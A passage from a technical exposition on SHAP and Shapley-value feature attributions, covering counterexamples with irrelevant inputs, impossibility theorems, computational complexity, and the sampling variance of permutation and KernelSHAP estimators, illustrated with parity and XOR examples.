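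*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes a search through Boolean functions of three and four variables for violations, including cases where an irrelevant input gets a larger attribution than a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that functions with such violations exist for any number of inputs above two or three.

Parity meets the standard because every bit is relevant (only the full set is sufficient to determine the output) and every bit gets ±1/(2*n*). AND does not meet it, because at (0,1) the first bit alone determines the output, which makes the second irrelevant, yet the second gets 1/8 under the uniform background. Irrelevant inputs can therefore receive credit without any XOR interaction.

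A zero for a *relevant* input is different. If the output is Boolean and an input belongs to a minimal sufficient set, then its contribution on joining the rest of that set cannot be zero, because without it the outcome was still open. Its attribution can be zero only if contributions with opposite signs cancel. Huang and Marques-Silva give a truth table that works out to

$$f=(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(x_2\wedge x_3\wedge x_4)\vee(x_1\wedge x_3\wedge\neg x_4).$$

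At (0,0,1,1) the output is 0, and the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,4}, so input 3 is irrelevant. Over the sixteen coalitions, the attributions for inputs 1 to 4 are −1/8, −1/3, 1/12 and 0, so the irrelevant input 3 outranks the relevant input 4. Input 4 adds 1/8 when it joins {1} and subtracts 1/8 when it joins {2}. It adds 1/4 when it joins {1,3} and subtracts 1/4 when it joins {2,3}. Its other contributions are zero. These contributions cancel as they do in XOR because the formula uses *x*₄ directly in one clause and negated in another.

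A more extreme example, with outputs other than 0 and 1, comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. If *x*₁ = 1, the output is 1. If *x*₁ = 0, it is 3 when *x*₂ and *x*₃ differ and 0 when they agree, which is XOR multiplied by 3. At (1,1,1) the output is 1, and fixing *x*₁ is enough to guarantee it. The other two inputs are irrelevant. The coalition values are:

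| Coalition | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 5/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 5/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Input 1 subtracts 1/4 from the average when it joins the empty coalition, {2}, or {3}, and adds 1/2 when it joins {2,3}. The weights for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its attribution is exactly 0. Input 2 changes the average only when it joins {3}, where it subtracts 3/4 with a weight of 1/6, so its attribution is −1/8. By symmetry, input 3 also gets −1/8. Inputs 2 and 3 therefore share the whole total, although neither can change the prediction, which input 1 alone determines.

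Input 1 gets exactly zero only when XOR is multiplied by 3, but the ranking is wrong for a range of multipliers. If XOR is multiplied by *k*, input 1 gets 1/2 − *k*/6 and the other two get −*k*/24 each. The irrelevant inputs outrank the relevant one in absolute value for any *k* between 2.4 and 4.

How damaging this is depends on what the outputs mean. If 0, 1 and 3 are arbitrary codes for classes, averaging them makes no sense and the attributions are worthless. If they are quantities, such as numbers of insurance claims, −1/8 has a valid interpretation. Someone who learns that *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1 before learning *x*₁ can rule out an output of 3 and should expect fewer claims. The attribution describes how learning the inputs moves the expected output from the average to the prediction. It doesn't show that *x*₂ is important *for this prediction*, though Huang and Marques-Silva are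 right that people read attributions as measures of such importance.

### Changing the game

Two years later the same critics offered a repair. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, argue that the fault lies in the game and that Shapley's rule can stay. One of their replacement games is

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

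Adding an input to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so contributions are never negative and cannot cancel. Létoffé and colleagues prove that in this game an input gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the example with the XOR branch, a coalition is sufficient whenever it contains input 1, and the attributions become (1, 0, 0). In the four-bit example, a coalition needs input 2 together with input 1 or input 4. The attributions become 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6, so input 4 now gets some credit. For *n*-bit parity, only the full coalition is sufficient, so each bit gets 1/*n* whatever the bits' values, and there is no baseline to choose.

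The repair loses much of what people want from SHAP. The attributions now always add up to 1, whether the output is far above the average or just below it, and none is negative. An applicant can learn that income belongs to a minimal reason for a decision, but not whether income counted for or against a higher score. A bit's share in a parity function still shrinks towards zero as the number of bits grows.

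Numerical outputs require a tolerance, which sets how large a change counts as a different prediction. Létoffé and colleagues illustrate their method with a small regression tree that outputs 1 if *x*₁ = 1. If *x*₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 when *x*₂ = 0 and 3/2 when *x*₂ = 1. At (1,1) the usual attributions are (0, 1/4), and with any tolerance below 1/2 the corrected ones are (1, 0). However, they state a tolerance of 0.5, and at exactly 0.5, under their definition, 3/2 counts as no different from 1. Fixing *x*₂ = 1 would then also be sufficient, and the corrected attributions would be (1/2, 1/2).

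The corrected attributions are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for certain logical circuits where the usual attributions take only polynomial time, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. The sufficiency requirement is also strict, because a single combination of the remaining inputs that changes the prediction makes a coalition worthless, even if that combination never occurs in practice.

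They therefore also proposed a milder game, the share of completions that leave the prediction unchanged, and built a version of the SHAP software around it that runs about as fast as the original. They tested both versions on six decision trees with outputs other than 0 and 1. Over the 112 possible combinations of input values, the ordinary software ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But for a Boolean function, "same prediction as here" is either the function itself or its negation, so the milder game can change the signs of the attributions but not their sizes. The four-bit example therefore keeps its wrong ranking. For XOR, the milder game gives each bit 1/4 whatever the bits' values, so the sign no longer shows whether a flip would raise or lower the output.

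### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can infer from attributions about how a model behaves near an input. Their results cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output over the baseline distribution as the reference level. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

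The theorems need two assumptions:

- The input in question is continuous, with an interval around its actual value in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour, and the baseline distribution has some probability outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

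Now let the user choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the output rises with the input and that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and may decide by any rule. Specificity is the rule's probability of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the same when the second is true, each taken for the worst model in the class. The main theorem states that

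$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already reaches equality. In the worst case, then, no way of reading the attributions does better than guessing.

The proof uses a construction that can be shown with one input. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 10, and take two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 5 at 10, one rising as it passes through 10 and the other falling. Completeness gives both an attribution of 5. In general, whatever the model does near the input, changing the function elsewhere can give the attribution any value. The construction doesn't require interaction, so the theorems are closer to a generalisation of Kumar and colleagues' curve than of XOR.

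The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues do not cover XOR on two-valued inputs. Their argument relies on an interval around the input's value, which a bit does not have, and they extend it only to discrete inputs with more than a few values. For a function of one bit, with the other value as the baseline, their conclusion is false because the attribution equals the effect of flipping the bit. The theorems do cover a network that computes XOR on real-valued inputs, but there they concern small changes, such as from 1 to 0.9, which are not of interest when the inputs represent bits.

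With two bits, interaction produces the same ambiguity by another route. At (1,1) with baseline (0,0), XOR and a model that always outputs 0 have identical attributions, (0, 0), and opposite answers to whether a flip matters. A uniform background doesn't help once the outputs can be any real numbers. Code the bits as *s*₁ and *s*₂, both +1 at the input to be explained and −1 when flipped, and write

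$$f=c_0+c_1s_1+c_2s_2+c_{12}s_1s_2.$$

The attributions are φ₁ = *c*₁ + *c*₁₂/2 and φ₂ = *c*₂ + *c*₁₂/2. Flipping the first bit changes the output from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*x*) − (2φ₁ + *c*₁₂). For any pair of attributions, the interaction *c*₁₂ can still take any value, with *c*₁ and *c*₂ adjusted to compensate, so the flip can change the output by any amount. For XOR at (1,1), φ₁ = −1/4 and *c*₁₂ = −1/2, so 2φ₁ + *c*₁₂ = −1, the value in the table for parity.

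Worst-case theorems don't establish whether the same problems arise in trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on eight datasets, training ten networks for each and computing attributions for twenty examples per network. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the actual change in the output with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both at finding the better direction to move an input and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The tests cover only small changes and simple thresholds on the attributions, so they don't rule out other uses.

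They advise defining the question and querying the model directly. With twenty bits, flipping each one in turn takes 21 runs of the model, including one on the original input, while computing the exact Shapley values with a single baseline takes more than a million.

### What a fair division is good for

Single-flip effects can also miss inputs that matter. For OR at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), flipping either bit alone changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1, so both flip effects are zero. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, which sensibly accounts for the output being 1 when the baseline gives 0. Flip effects also need not sum to the difference between the output and a reference value. For ten-bit parity, their absolute values sum to 10, although the output differs from its average by only 1/2. Shapley's axioms offer a principled way to divide the difference between an output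 and a reference among the inputs, but for XOR at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), that difference is zero.

The division becomes more informative when the total measures something that is large for XOR, such as the statistical dependence between a set of inputs and the label in the data. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) use this dependence in place of the model's output. One of their measures is distance correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, is zero only if two quantities are independent. They generated 10,000 records with two fair bits as inputs and their XOR as the label. They also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the same problem, and it reached perfect accuracy.

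| Method | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence of the label on each bit alone | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values of distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| SHAP on the XGBoost model | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| XGBoost's built-in importance | 1 | 0 |

Each bit alone is independent of the label, but the two bits together determine it, and the pair's distance correlation with the label is 0.53. A bit therefore contributes 0 if it joins first and 0.53 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.265. The contributions never change sign, so they don't cancel when averaged.

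XGBoost's built-in score for an input measures the accuracy gained where the trees split on it. For XOR, all the gain comes from the second split, after the trees have already split on the other bit. The score in effect reflects only one order of adding the bits, and Fryer and colleagues note that the full credit can go to either bit. The Shapley value averages over both orders, which gives a better answer here.

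Fryer and colleagues caution that their measures can decrease when an input is added, so contributions can be negative. A dependence in the data always appears in the sum of the attributions, but it may not appear in the attribution of any one input. The values describe how the label, not a model's output, depends on the inputs across a whole dataset, so they cannot explain a single prediction. To diagnose a model, Fryer and colleagues divide up the dependence of its predictions in the same way and compare each input's share with its share for the label. If the two shares differ, the model may have misjudged that input.

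## How sampling turns interactions into error

All the attributions so far used the value of every coalition. For models with many inputs, this takes too much computation unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

### When exact computation is possible

An analyst who can run a model but not look inside it must evaluate all 2ⁿ coalitions of its n inputs to get exact attributions. Each coalition's value enters every input's Shapley formula, with a plus sign if the input belongs to the coalition and a minus sign if it doesn't, so leaving out even one value leaves the attributions undetermined. Sampling can still work because most coalitions have little effect individually. With twenty inputs, changing the value of one ten-member coalition by 1 moves each attribution by less than a millionth.

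Access to the model's structure can remove the need for enumeration. In a decision tree with a single baseline, each coalition produces a mixed record that ends in one leaf. Take a leaf with output *c*, and look at the inputs tested on the way to it. Let *A* be the inputs for which only the actual value passes the tests, and *B* those for which only the baseline value does. If every other input on the path passes with either value, the mixed record reaches the leaf exactly when the coalition contains all of *A* and none of *B*. (If some input fails with both values, no mixed record gets there.) The leaf then contributes

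$$c\,\frac{(|A|-1)!\,|B|!}{(|A|+|B|)!}\ \text{ to each input in }A,\qquad -c\,\frac{|A|!\,(|B|-1)!}{(|A|+|B|)!}\ \text{ to each input in }B.$$

By the linearity axiom, adding these amounts over all leaves gives the exact attributions. For XOR at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the leaf for *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives 1/2 to *a* and −1/2 to *b*. The leaf for *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 gives −1/2 to *a* and 1/2 to *b*, so both attributions are 0. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and background records. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists exact algorithms for several other structures, including linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

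A decision tree for *n*-bit parity has 2ⁿ leaves because every path must test every bit. An ordered binary decision diagram needs at most two nodes per bit, because paths can merge and the diagram only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proves that exact attributions take polynomial time for such diagrams if the inputs are independent, which makes even hundred-bit parity manageable.

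Their result covers all Boolean circuits that are *decomposable* and *deterministic*. A circuit is decomposable if the branches that feed an AND gate never share an input, and deterministic if the branches that feed an OR gate are never true together. XOR, written as "*a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*", has both properties. If the inputs are independent, the expected value of an AND gate is the product of its branches' expected values, and the expected value of an OR gate is the sum, so one pass through the circuit gives the value of a coalition. The Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, so an algorithm can carry totals for each size through the circuit instead of handling coalitions one by one.

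Without either property, the problem becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. This is already true for formulas written as an OR of ANDs. Arenas and colleagues show that, under standard complexity assumptions, no fast randomised algorithm can guarantee a small *relative* error for these formulas, even when no variable is negated and no clause has more than two variables. Such formulas are monotonic, so exact attribution can be hard even without XOR. Sampling is still useful because it controls the absolute error. It can bring an estimate within 0.05 of the true value, but if that value is tiny, it can't reliably bring the estimate within 5% of it.

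For other models, the difficulty of exact computation also depends on the game. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that baseline and marginal attributions take polynomial time for decision trees and for ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees. Conditional attributions for these models are NP-hard when the distribution comes from a finite dataset. Marginal attributions are also hard for ensembles that output the class with the most votes, because an algorithm can no longer use the linearity axiom to treat each tree separately. For neural networks, the paper proves hardness even with a single baseline. These are worst-case results, and a network with ten inputs has only 1,024 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. With fifty inputs, sampling is usually the only option.

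### Sampling joining orders

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all *n*! joining orders with an average over a few random ones. The plain version has four steps:

1. Evaluate the game for the empty coalition and the full one.
2. Draw a joining order at random.
3. Let the inputs join in that order, evaluate the game after each arrival, and credit the change to the input that has just joined.
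4. Repeat for *m* independent orders and average each input's credits.

Each sampled order gives one marginal contribution for every input and requires *n* − 1 evaluations beyond *v*(∅) and *v*(*N*). The contributions in each order add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency for any number of orders. They are also unbiased, so they equal the Shapley values on average over repeated runs. The variance of an input's estimate is the variance of its marginal contribution in a single random order, divided by the number of orders sampled, *m*.

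In an additive game, an input contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which inputs are added, so a single order gives its exact Shapley value. When inputs interact, their contributions depend on the order, and this variation is the only source of sampling error.

Take three-bit parity at (1,1,1) with an all-zeros baseline, where each bit's exact attribution is 1/3. In every order, the bits that join first and last each contribute +1 and the one between them contributes −1, so no single order gives 1/3 to any bit. Since a bit contributes +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, the variance of one draw is

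$$\operatorname{Var}=1-\left(\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac89.$$

A standard error of 0.05, which is still 15% of the true value, therefore requires (8/9)/0.05² ≈ 356 orders. Sampling that many makes little sense for a game with eight coalitions, but suppose the three bits belong to a model with twelve inputs and don't interact with the other nine. The variance stays at 8/9, because the three bits still join in a random order relative to one another. Each order now requires eleven evaluations, so 356 orders require about 3,900, against 4,096 for exact enumeration. Storing the values would avoid about half of the 3,900 evaluations, because the same small and large coalitions come up repeatedly. If all twelve bits enter the parity, the true attributions are 0 and each contribution is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The variance rises to 1, so the same standard error requires 400 orders and about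 4,400 evaluations, more than exact enumeration.

This lets us check the claim by Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues that sign changes make Shapley estimates highly sensitive to sampling. For functions with outputs 0 and 1 and a single baseline, an input's nonzero contributions in a monotonic game are all 1 or all −1. Their variance, including the zeros, is therefore at most 1/4, and 100 orders are always enough for a standard error of 0.05. With sign changes, the variance can reach 1, which requires 400 orders. So for the same absolute error, sign changes increase the worst-case number of orders by at most a factor of four.

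The claim is right for someone who wants the error to be small relative to the attribution, because the penalty is then larger. With 21 bits, all equal to 1, AND and parity both give each bit an attribution of 1/21. Reducing the standard error to half of that takes 80 sampled orders for AND and 1,760 for parity. Parity needs more because every contribution is +1 or −1 and they mostly cancel, leaving a small average, while under AND nearly all contributions are zero.

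### Sampling coalitions for KernelSHAP

Plain KernelSHAP draws coalitions instead of complete orders:

1. Evaluate the empty and full coalitions, which fix the base value and the sum of the attributions.
2. Draw a coalition size *k* between 1 and *n* − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(*k*(*n* − *k*)), and then draw a random coalition of that size.
3. Evaluate the game for that coalition, and repeat until there are *m* coalitions.
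4. Fit the additive surrogate to the sampled values by least squares while keeping the sum fixed.

The regression in the last step gives each draw equal weight, because the drawing probabilities already include the KernelSHAP weights.

Mayer and Wüthrich use the fixed sum to eliminate the last attribution, which leaves *n* − 1 unknowns. Write *zⱼ* = 1 if input *j* belongs to the coalition and 0 otherwise, and set *v*(∅) = 0 by subtracting the base value. Each coalition then supplies a row *x* with entries *zⱼ* − *zₙ* and a target *y* = *v*(*S*) − *zₙv*(*N*). Stacking the rows into a matrix *X*, called the design, gives

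$$\hat\phi=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

A unique solution requires *n* − 1 linearly independent rows (full rank). In an additive game, the true attributions satisfy every row, so any full-rank sample recovers them exactly. When inputs interact, no single set of attributions satisfies every row, and the solution depends on which rows are sampled.

For three-bit parity, the surrogate with attributions of 1/3 predicts 1/3 for a single bit, where the game is worth 1, and 2/3 for a pair, where it is worth 0. The best linear fit therefore misses all six proper coalitions (all but the empty and full ones) by 2/3. The misses balance over the whole set, but not in a small sample:

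| Sampled coalitions | Conditions, with the sum fixed at 1 | Estimate for bits 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} | φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 1 | (1, 1, −1) |
| {1,2}, {1,3} | φ₁ + φ₂ = 0, φ₁ + φ₃ = 0 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| {1}, {1,2} | φ₁ = 1, φ₁ + φ₂ = 0 | (1, −1, 1) |
| {1}, {2,3} | φ₁ = 1, φ₂ + φ₃ = 0 | no unique solution |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | φ₁ = φ₂ = φ₃ = 1 (contradictory) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Any two sampled coalitions that determine a unique solution assign 1 to two of the bits and −1 to the third, as a single joining order does. These estimates are wrong, yet they fit their samples perfectly. The correct estimate in the last row misses each of its three sampled coalitions by 2/3, so a good fit to the sampled coalitions is poor evidence that the attributions are accurate.

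### The covariance of the estimate

For larger samples, Mayer and Wüthrich derived how much the estimates vary. If the game is not additive and *m* is large, the errors are approximately normal, with covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi)\approx\frac1m\,\mathcal J^{-1}\mathcal I\,\mathcal J^{-1},\qquad \mathcal J=\mathbb E[xx^\top],\qquad \mathcal I=\mathbb E[r(S)^2\,xx^\top].$$

Here *r*(*S*) is the residual, the difference between the game's value and the prediction of the best linear surrogate. The expectations are over coalitions drawn with the KernelSHAP probabilities.

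The matrix 𝒥 describes how well the sampling scheme separates the inputs. It depends on which inputs tend to appear in the same coalitions, but not on the game. The matrix ℐ averages the same products of rows as 𝒥, but weights each by the squared residual, so coalitions that the linear surrogate predicts badly count most. Multiplying ℐ on both sides by the inverse of 𝒥 converts these prediction errors into errors in the attributions. In an additive game every residual is zero, so ℐ is zero too.

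All squared residuals for three-bit parity are 4/9, which makes ℐ equal to 4/9 times 𝒥. The calculation reduces to

$$\mathcal J=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathcal J^{-1}\mathcal I\,\mathcal J^{-1}=\frac49\,\mathcal J^{-1}=\frac49\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are 8/9, the variance of one joining order. The off-diagonal entries are negative because the sum is fixed, so overestimating one bit tends to mean underestimating another. The same method gives the following variances, all for an input of ones:

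| Game | Exact attributions | Variance per joining order | Variance per sampled coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 3b, zero baseline | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of two bits, zero baseline | 1/2 each | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| XOR of two bits, zero baseline | 0 each | 1 | 1 |
| Three-bit parity, zero baseline | 1/3 each | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Three-bit parity, uniform background | 1/6 each | 1/18 | 5/36 |

A uniform background makes the Shapley values of parity much easier to estimate than a zero baseline does, because only the last bit to join the coalition changes the value. For three bits, each sampled joining order takes two evaluations and each sampled coalition takes one. KernelSHAP therefore needs half as many evaluations as permutation sampling when the baseline is zero, but slightly more when the background is uniform.

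Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on their exponential game with four inputs. They repeated KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536 coalitions. The formula matched the observed standard deviations even at 256, and the bias was negligible. But the game has only 14 proper coalitions, so even the smallest sample drew each one many times on average. This test doesn't show how well the formula works when the sample covers a small fraction of the coalitions.

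An analyst who doesn't know the exact attributions also has to estimate ℐ from the fitted residuals. With the sample {1} and {2}, those residuals are zero, so the formula would give a standard error of zero even though the attributions are off by 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. The residuals are informative about the rest of the game only if the sample has many more coalitions than inputs.

KernelSHAP is accurate largely because its regression removes the additive part of the game. Covert and Lee compared it with a variant that uses the exact probabilities of inputs appearing together instead of their frequencies in the sample. The variant is unbiased, but its estimates vary from sample to sample even when the game is additive. On four datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many coalitions as ordinary KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy. Over 250 runs on a census dataset, nearly all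 of KernelSHAP's error was variance. Mayer and Wüthrich add that KernelSHAP can't be strictly unbiased, because some samples have no unique solution. In practice, this matters far less than the variance.

### Which inputs receive the error

An interaction between two inputs can distort KernelSHAP's estimate for a third input that isn't part of it. Suppose XOR is evaluated at (1,1) with a zero baseline and has an added dummy input *c*, so all three exact attributions are 0. If the sample consists of {*a*} and {*b*}, the regression sets φₐ = 1 and φ_b = 1. The attributions must sum to 0, so *c* gets −2, the largest of the three in absolute value. If *c* instead added 5 to every coalition it joined, it would get 3 instead of 5. Permutation sampling avoids this error because it averages only the changes in output when *c* joins a coalition, which are always 0 in the first case and 5 in the second.

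Larger samples shrink the leakage but don't eliminate it. For this game, the covariance formula gives the dummy's estimated attribution a variance of 2/3 per sampled coalition, compared with 5/3 for each of the XOR bits. After 100 sampled coalitions, the standard error of the dummy's attribution is about 0.08.

Unlike KernelSHAP, permutation sampling also keeps errors within groups of inputs when the game is a sum of parts, each involving only its own group. When an input joins, the change depends only on which members of its group are already present, so the changes within a group add up to that group's total effect in any order. Only the division of that total among the group's members is subject to sampling error. Mayer and Wüthrich call this property *additive recovery*.

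They demonstrate the difference with a game of five inputs. Its first part contains inputs 1 and 2, with no interaction beyond the pair, and its second part is an exponential function of inputs 3, 4 and 5. Both estimators use paired sampling, which draws each order with its reverse and each coalition with its complement. One order and its reverse give:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
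| Exact Shapley value | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 |
| Permutation estimate | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 |

Permutation sampling gives exact estimates for the first two inputs. Pairing the orders ensures that it divides this group's total correctly between them, whereas an unpaired order would guarantee only the total. The estimates for the other three inputs are poor, with an error of 0.88 for input 4, but the errors cancel, and the group's total of 0.2719 is correct. KernelSHAP, with 100 sampled coalitions and their complements, gives −0.8593 for input 1. This is still off by 0.044, even though input 1 is in the simple part of the game and the 200 draws come from only 30 proper coalitions.

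In a second example, nine inputs form three separate groups. A single permutation recovers all three group totals, while KernelSHAP with 100 samples gives the third group a total of −0.9400 instead of −0.7954. With permutation sampling, the third group has by far the smallest variances, so most of KernelSHAP's error in that group's total probably comes from interactions in the other groups.

This leakage is the trade-off for using each evaluation more fully. In a joining order, as Fumagalli and colleagues point out in *PolySHAP*, one evaluation informs at most two attributions, those of the input that has just joined and the input that joins next. In the regression, it affects all of them. For the twelve-input model with a three-bit parity, the covariance formula gives each parity bit's attribution a variance of about 2.1 per sampled coalition if the other nine inputs are dummies. A standard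 error of 0.05 then takes about 850 evaluations, compared with 3,900 for permutation sampling. But with that many evaluations, each dummy's attribution has a standard error of about 0.04, whereas permutation sampling would make it exactly zero.

Tests on real models also favour regression on overall error. *An Odd Estimator*, by Fumagalli and colleagues, compared estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 inputs, allowing about 100 evaluations per input. The mean squared error of permutation sampling was between 3 and 16 times that of LeverageSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP whose different choice of coalitions may explain some of the gap. An analyst who can run only a few evaluations and wants a good overall approximation has reason to prefer regression. Permutation sampling is safer for checking whether the model uses an input at all, since any non-zero estimate proves that the input changed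 the game's value somewhere. An input with a zero estimate may still matter, because contributions can cancel or the sampled orders can miss the relevant coalitions.

### Noise in the values of the game

So far, we have assumed that each evaluation returns the exact value of a coalition. Under the marginal rule, software usually approximates that value with a limited number of background records. This causes error even if the analyst evaluates every coalition and the game is additive.

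A marginal attribution is an average over the background records, so its variance is the variance between records divided by the number of records. For XOR at (1,0) with a uniform population, *a* gets 1 from the quarter of records that are (0,0) and 0 from the rest, so its true attribution is 0.25 and the variance between records is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The standard error is 0.043 with 100 background records, about 17% of the true value, and 0.019 with 500.

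If the analyst also samples joining orders, both errors contribute:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_a)\approx\frac{1/16}{m}+\frac{3/16}{B}.$$

Here *m* is the number of orders and *B* is the number of background records. With 100 of each, the standard error is about 0.05. Increasing the number of orders to 10,000 only lowers it to 0.043, because all the orders use the same 100 records.

Drawing a new background record for each order removes this floor. Covert and Lee develop the idea for games with random values and apply it to KernelSHAP, where every sampled coalition gets its own random draw. In the XOR example, the variance from one random order is 7/16 with one random record, compared with 1/16 with exact averages. But each coalition then needs one run of the model instead of 100, and the estimate converges to the value for the whole population. Covert and Lee tested the approach on two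 methods that explain a model's behaviour across a dataset. Estimators that computed the full average for every coalition were too slow to run to convergence, and estimators that used fresh draws were much faster.

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Yuan and colleagues found that larger backgrounds made SHAP values and input rankings more stable. They recommend using the largest background that computing time allows, perhaps the entire training set, and estimating that time with a pilot run on about 100 records. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one deep learning model. Hwang and colleagues found that improved estimators did not stop repeated runs from disagreeing. A better estimator for a fixed game can't remove the variation from drawing a new background each time.

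Results that software documentation calls "exact" can therefore still contain error from the background sample. An R package for KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition by default for up to eight inputs, and its manual, R Project's *Kernel SHAP*, describes the results as exact "regarding the selected background data". The package's page on CRAN, the main repository for R software, suggests a background of up to 500 training records. Mayer and Wüthrich's covariance formula also leaves out error from the background sample, because it treats the game as known. In the XOR example with 100 background records, the formula's standard error would approach zero as the number of sampled coalitions grew, but the actual standard error would stay at 0.043.

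## Choosing coalitions and checking that the estimate is stable

An analyst who can't evaluate every coalition has to choose which ones to evaluate. Most of these choices affect the estimate's accuracy only moderately, but for parity, pairing can remove the sampling error completely or double the number of evaluations needed, depending on whether the number of bits is even or odd.

### Coalition sizes

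Plain KernelSHAP draws a coalition size *s* with probability proportional to 1/(*s*(*n* − *s*)), which favours very small and very large coalitions. LeverageSHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) instead samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. The leverage of a data point measures how strongly it can pull a fitted regression towards itself. In KernelSHAP's regression, a coalition's leverage score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size (Fumagalli and colleagues, *PolySHAP*), so LeverageSHAP selects every size equally often. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) favours a rule between the two, with size probabilities proportional to 1/√(*s*(*n* − *s*)). Under either alternative, the regression has to weight each sampled coalition by its KernelSHAP weight divided by the probability of drawing it.

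When all inputs are interchangeable, as in parity, the covariance formula for large samples reduces to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{r_s^2}{q_s\,s(n-s)},$$

where *q*ₛ is the probability of drawing size *s* and *r*ₛ is the residual of the best linear surrogate at that size. The table applies it to 20-bit parity with all bits equal to 1 and an all-zeros baseline.

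| Probability of size s | Draws with 1 or 19 members | Draws with 10 members | Variance per sampled coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/(s(n − s)) | 30% | 2.8% | 3.5 |
| Proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)) | 18% | 4.0% | 3.4 |
| Equal for all sizes | 11% | 5.3% | 4.1 |

The three rules give similar variances here. Li and colleagues prove that the middle rule minimises the number of evaluations in their guarantee, which covers every game with bounded values. Their guarantees for the other two rules contain an extra factor of log *n*. But the proof covers unbiased estimators that average over samples, whereas KernelSHAP fits a regression.

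Leverage scores come with a guarantee for the regression itself. Let *E*(φ) be the surrogate's weighted squared error over all coalitions. Musco and Witter's theorem, in the form that Fumagalli and colleagues give in *PolySHAP*, says that with probability 1 − δ

$$E(\hat\phi)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,E(\phi)\quad\text{if}\quad m=O\!\Big(n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\Big).$$

The theorem compares the fitted surrogate with the best linear one. For parity, even the best one fits badly, and a small *relative* excess leaves room for a large error in the attributions. Because both sets of attributions have the same sum, the excess is proportional to the squared distance between them, which gives

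$$\frac1n\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{\overline{r_s^2}}{s(n-s)},$$

with the average squared residual at each size in the numerator. For 21-bit parity the sum on the right is 0.158 and each true attribution is 1/21. To guarantee a typical error of at most half that value, ε has to be about 0.0036. With δ = 0.05, the second term in the sample size is then about 117,000, before an unspecified constant. The covariance formula suggests that about 4,200 coalitions already bring the standard error down to this level under plain KernelSHAP sampling. The guarantee asks for far more because it has to hold for every game.

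### Pairing and the parity of parity

To see what happens when an analyst pairs each coalition with its complement, or each joining order with its reverse, split the game into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}2.$$

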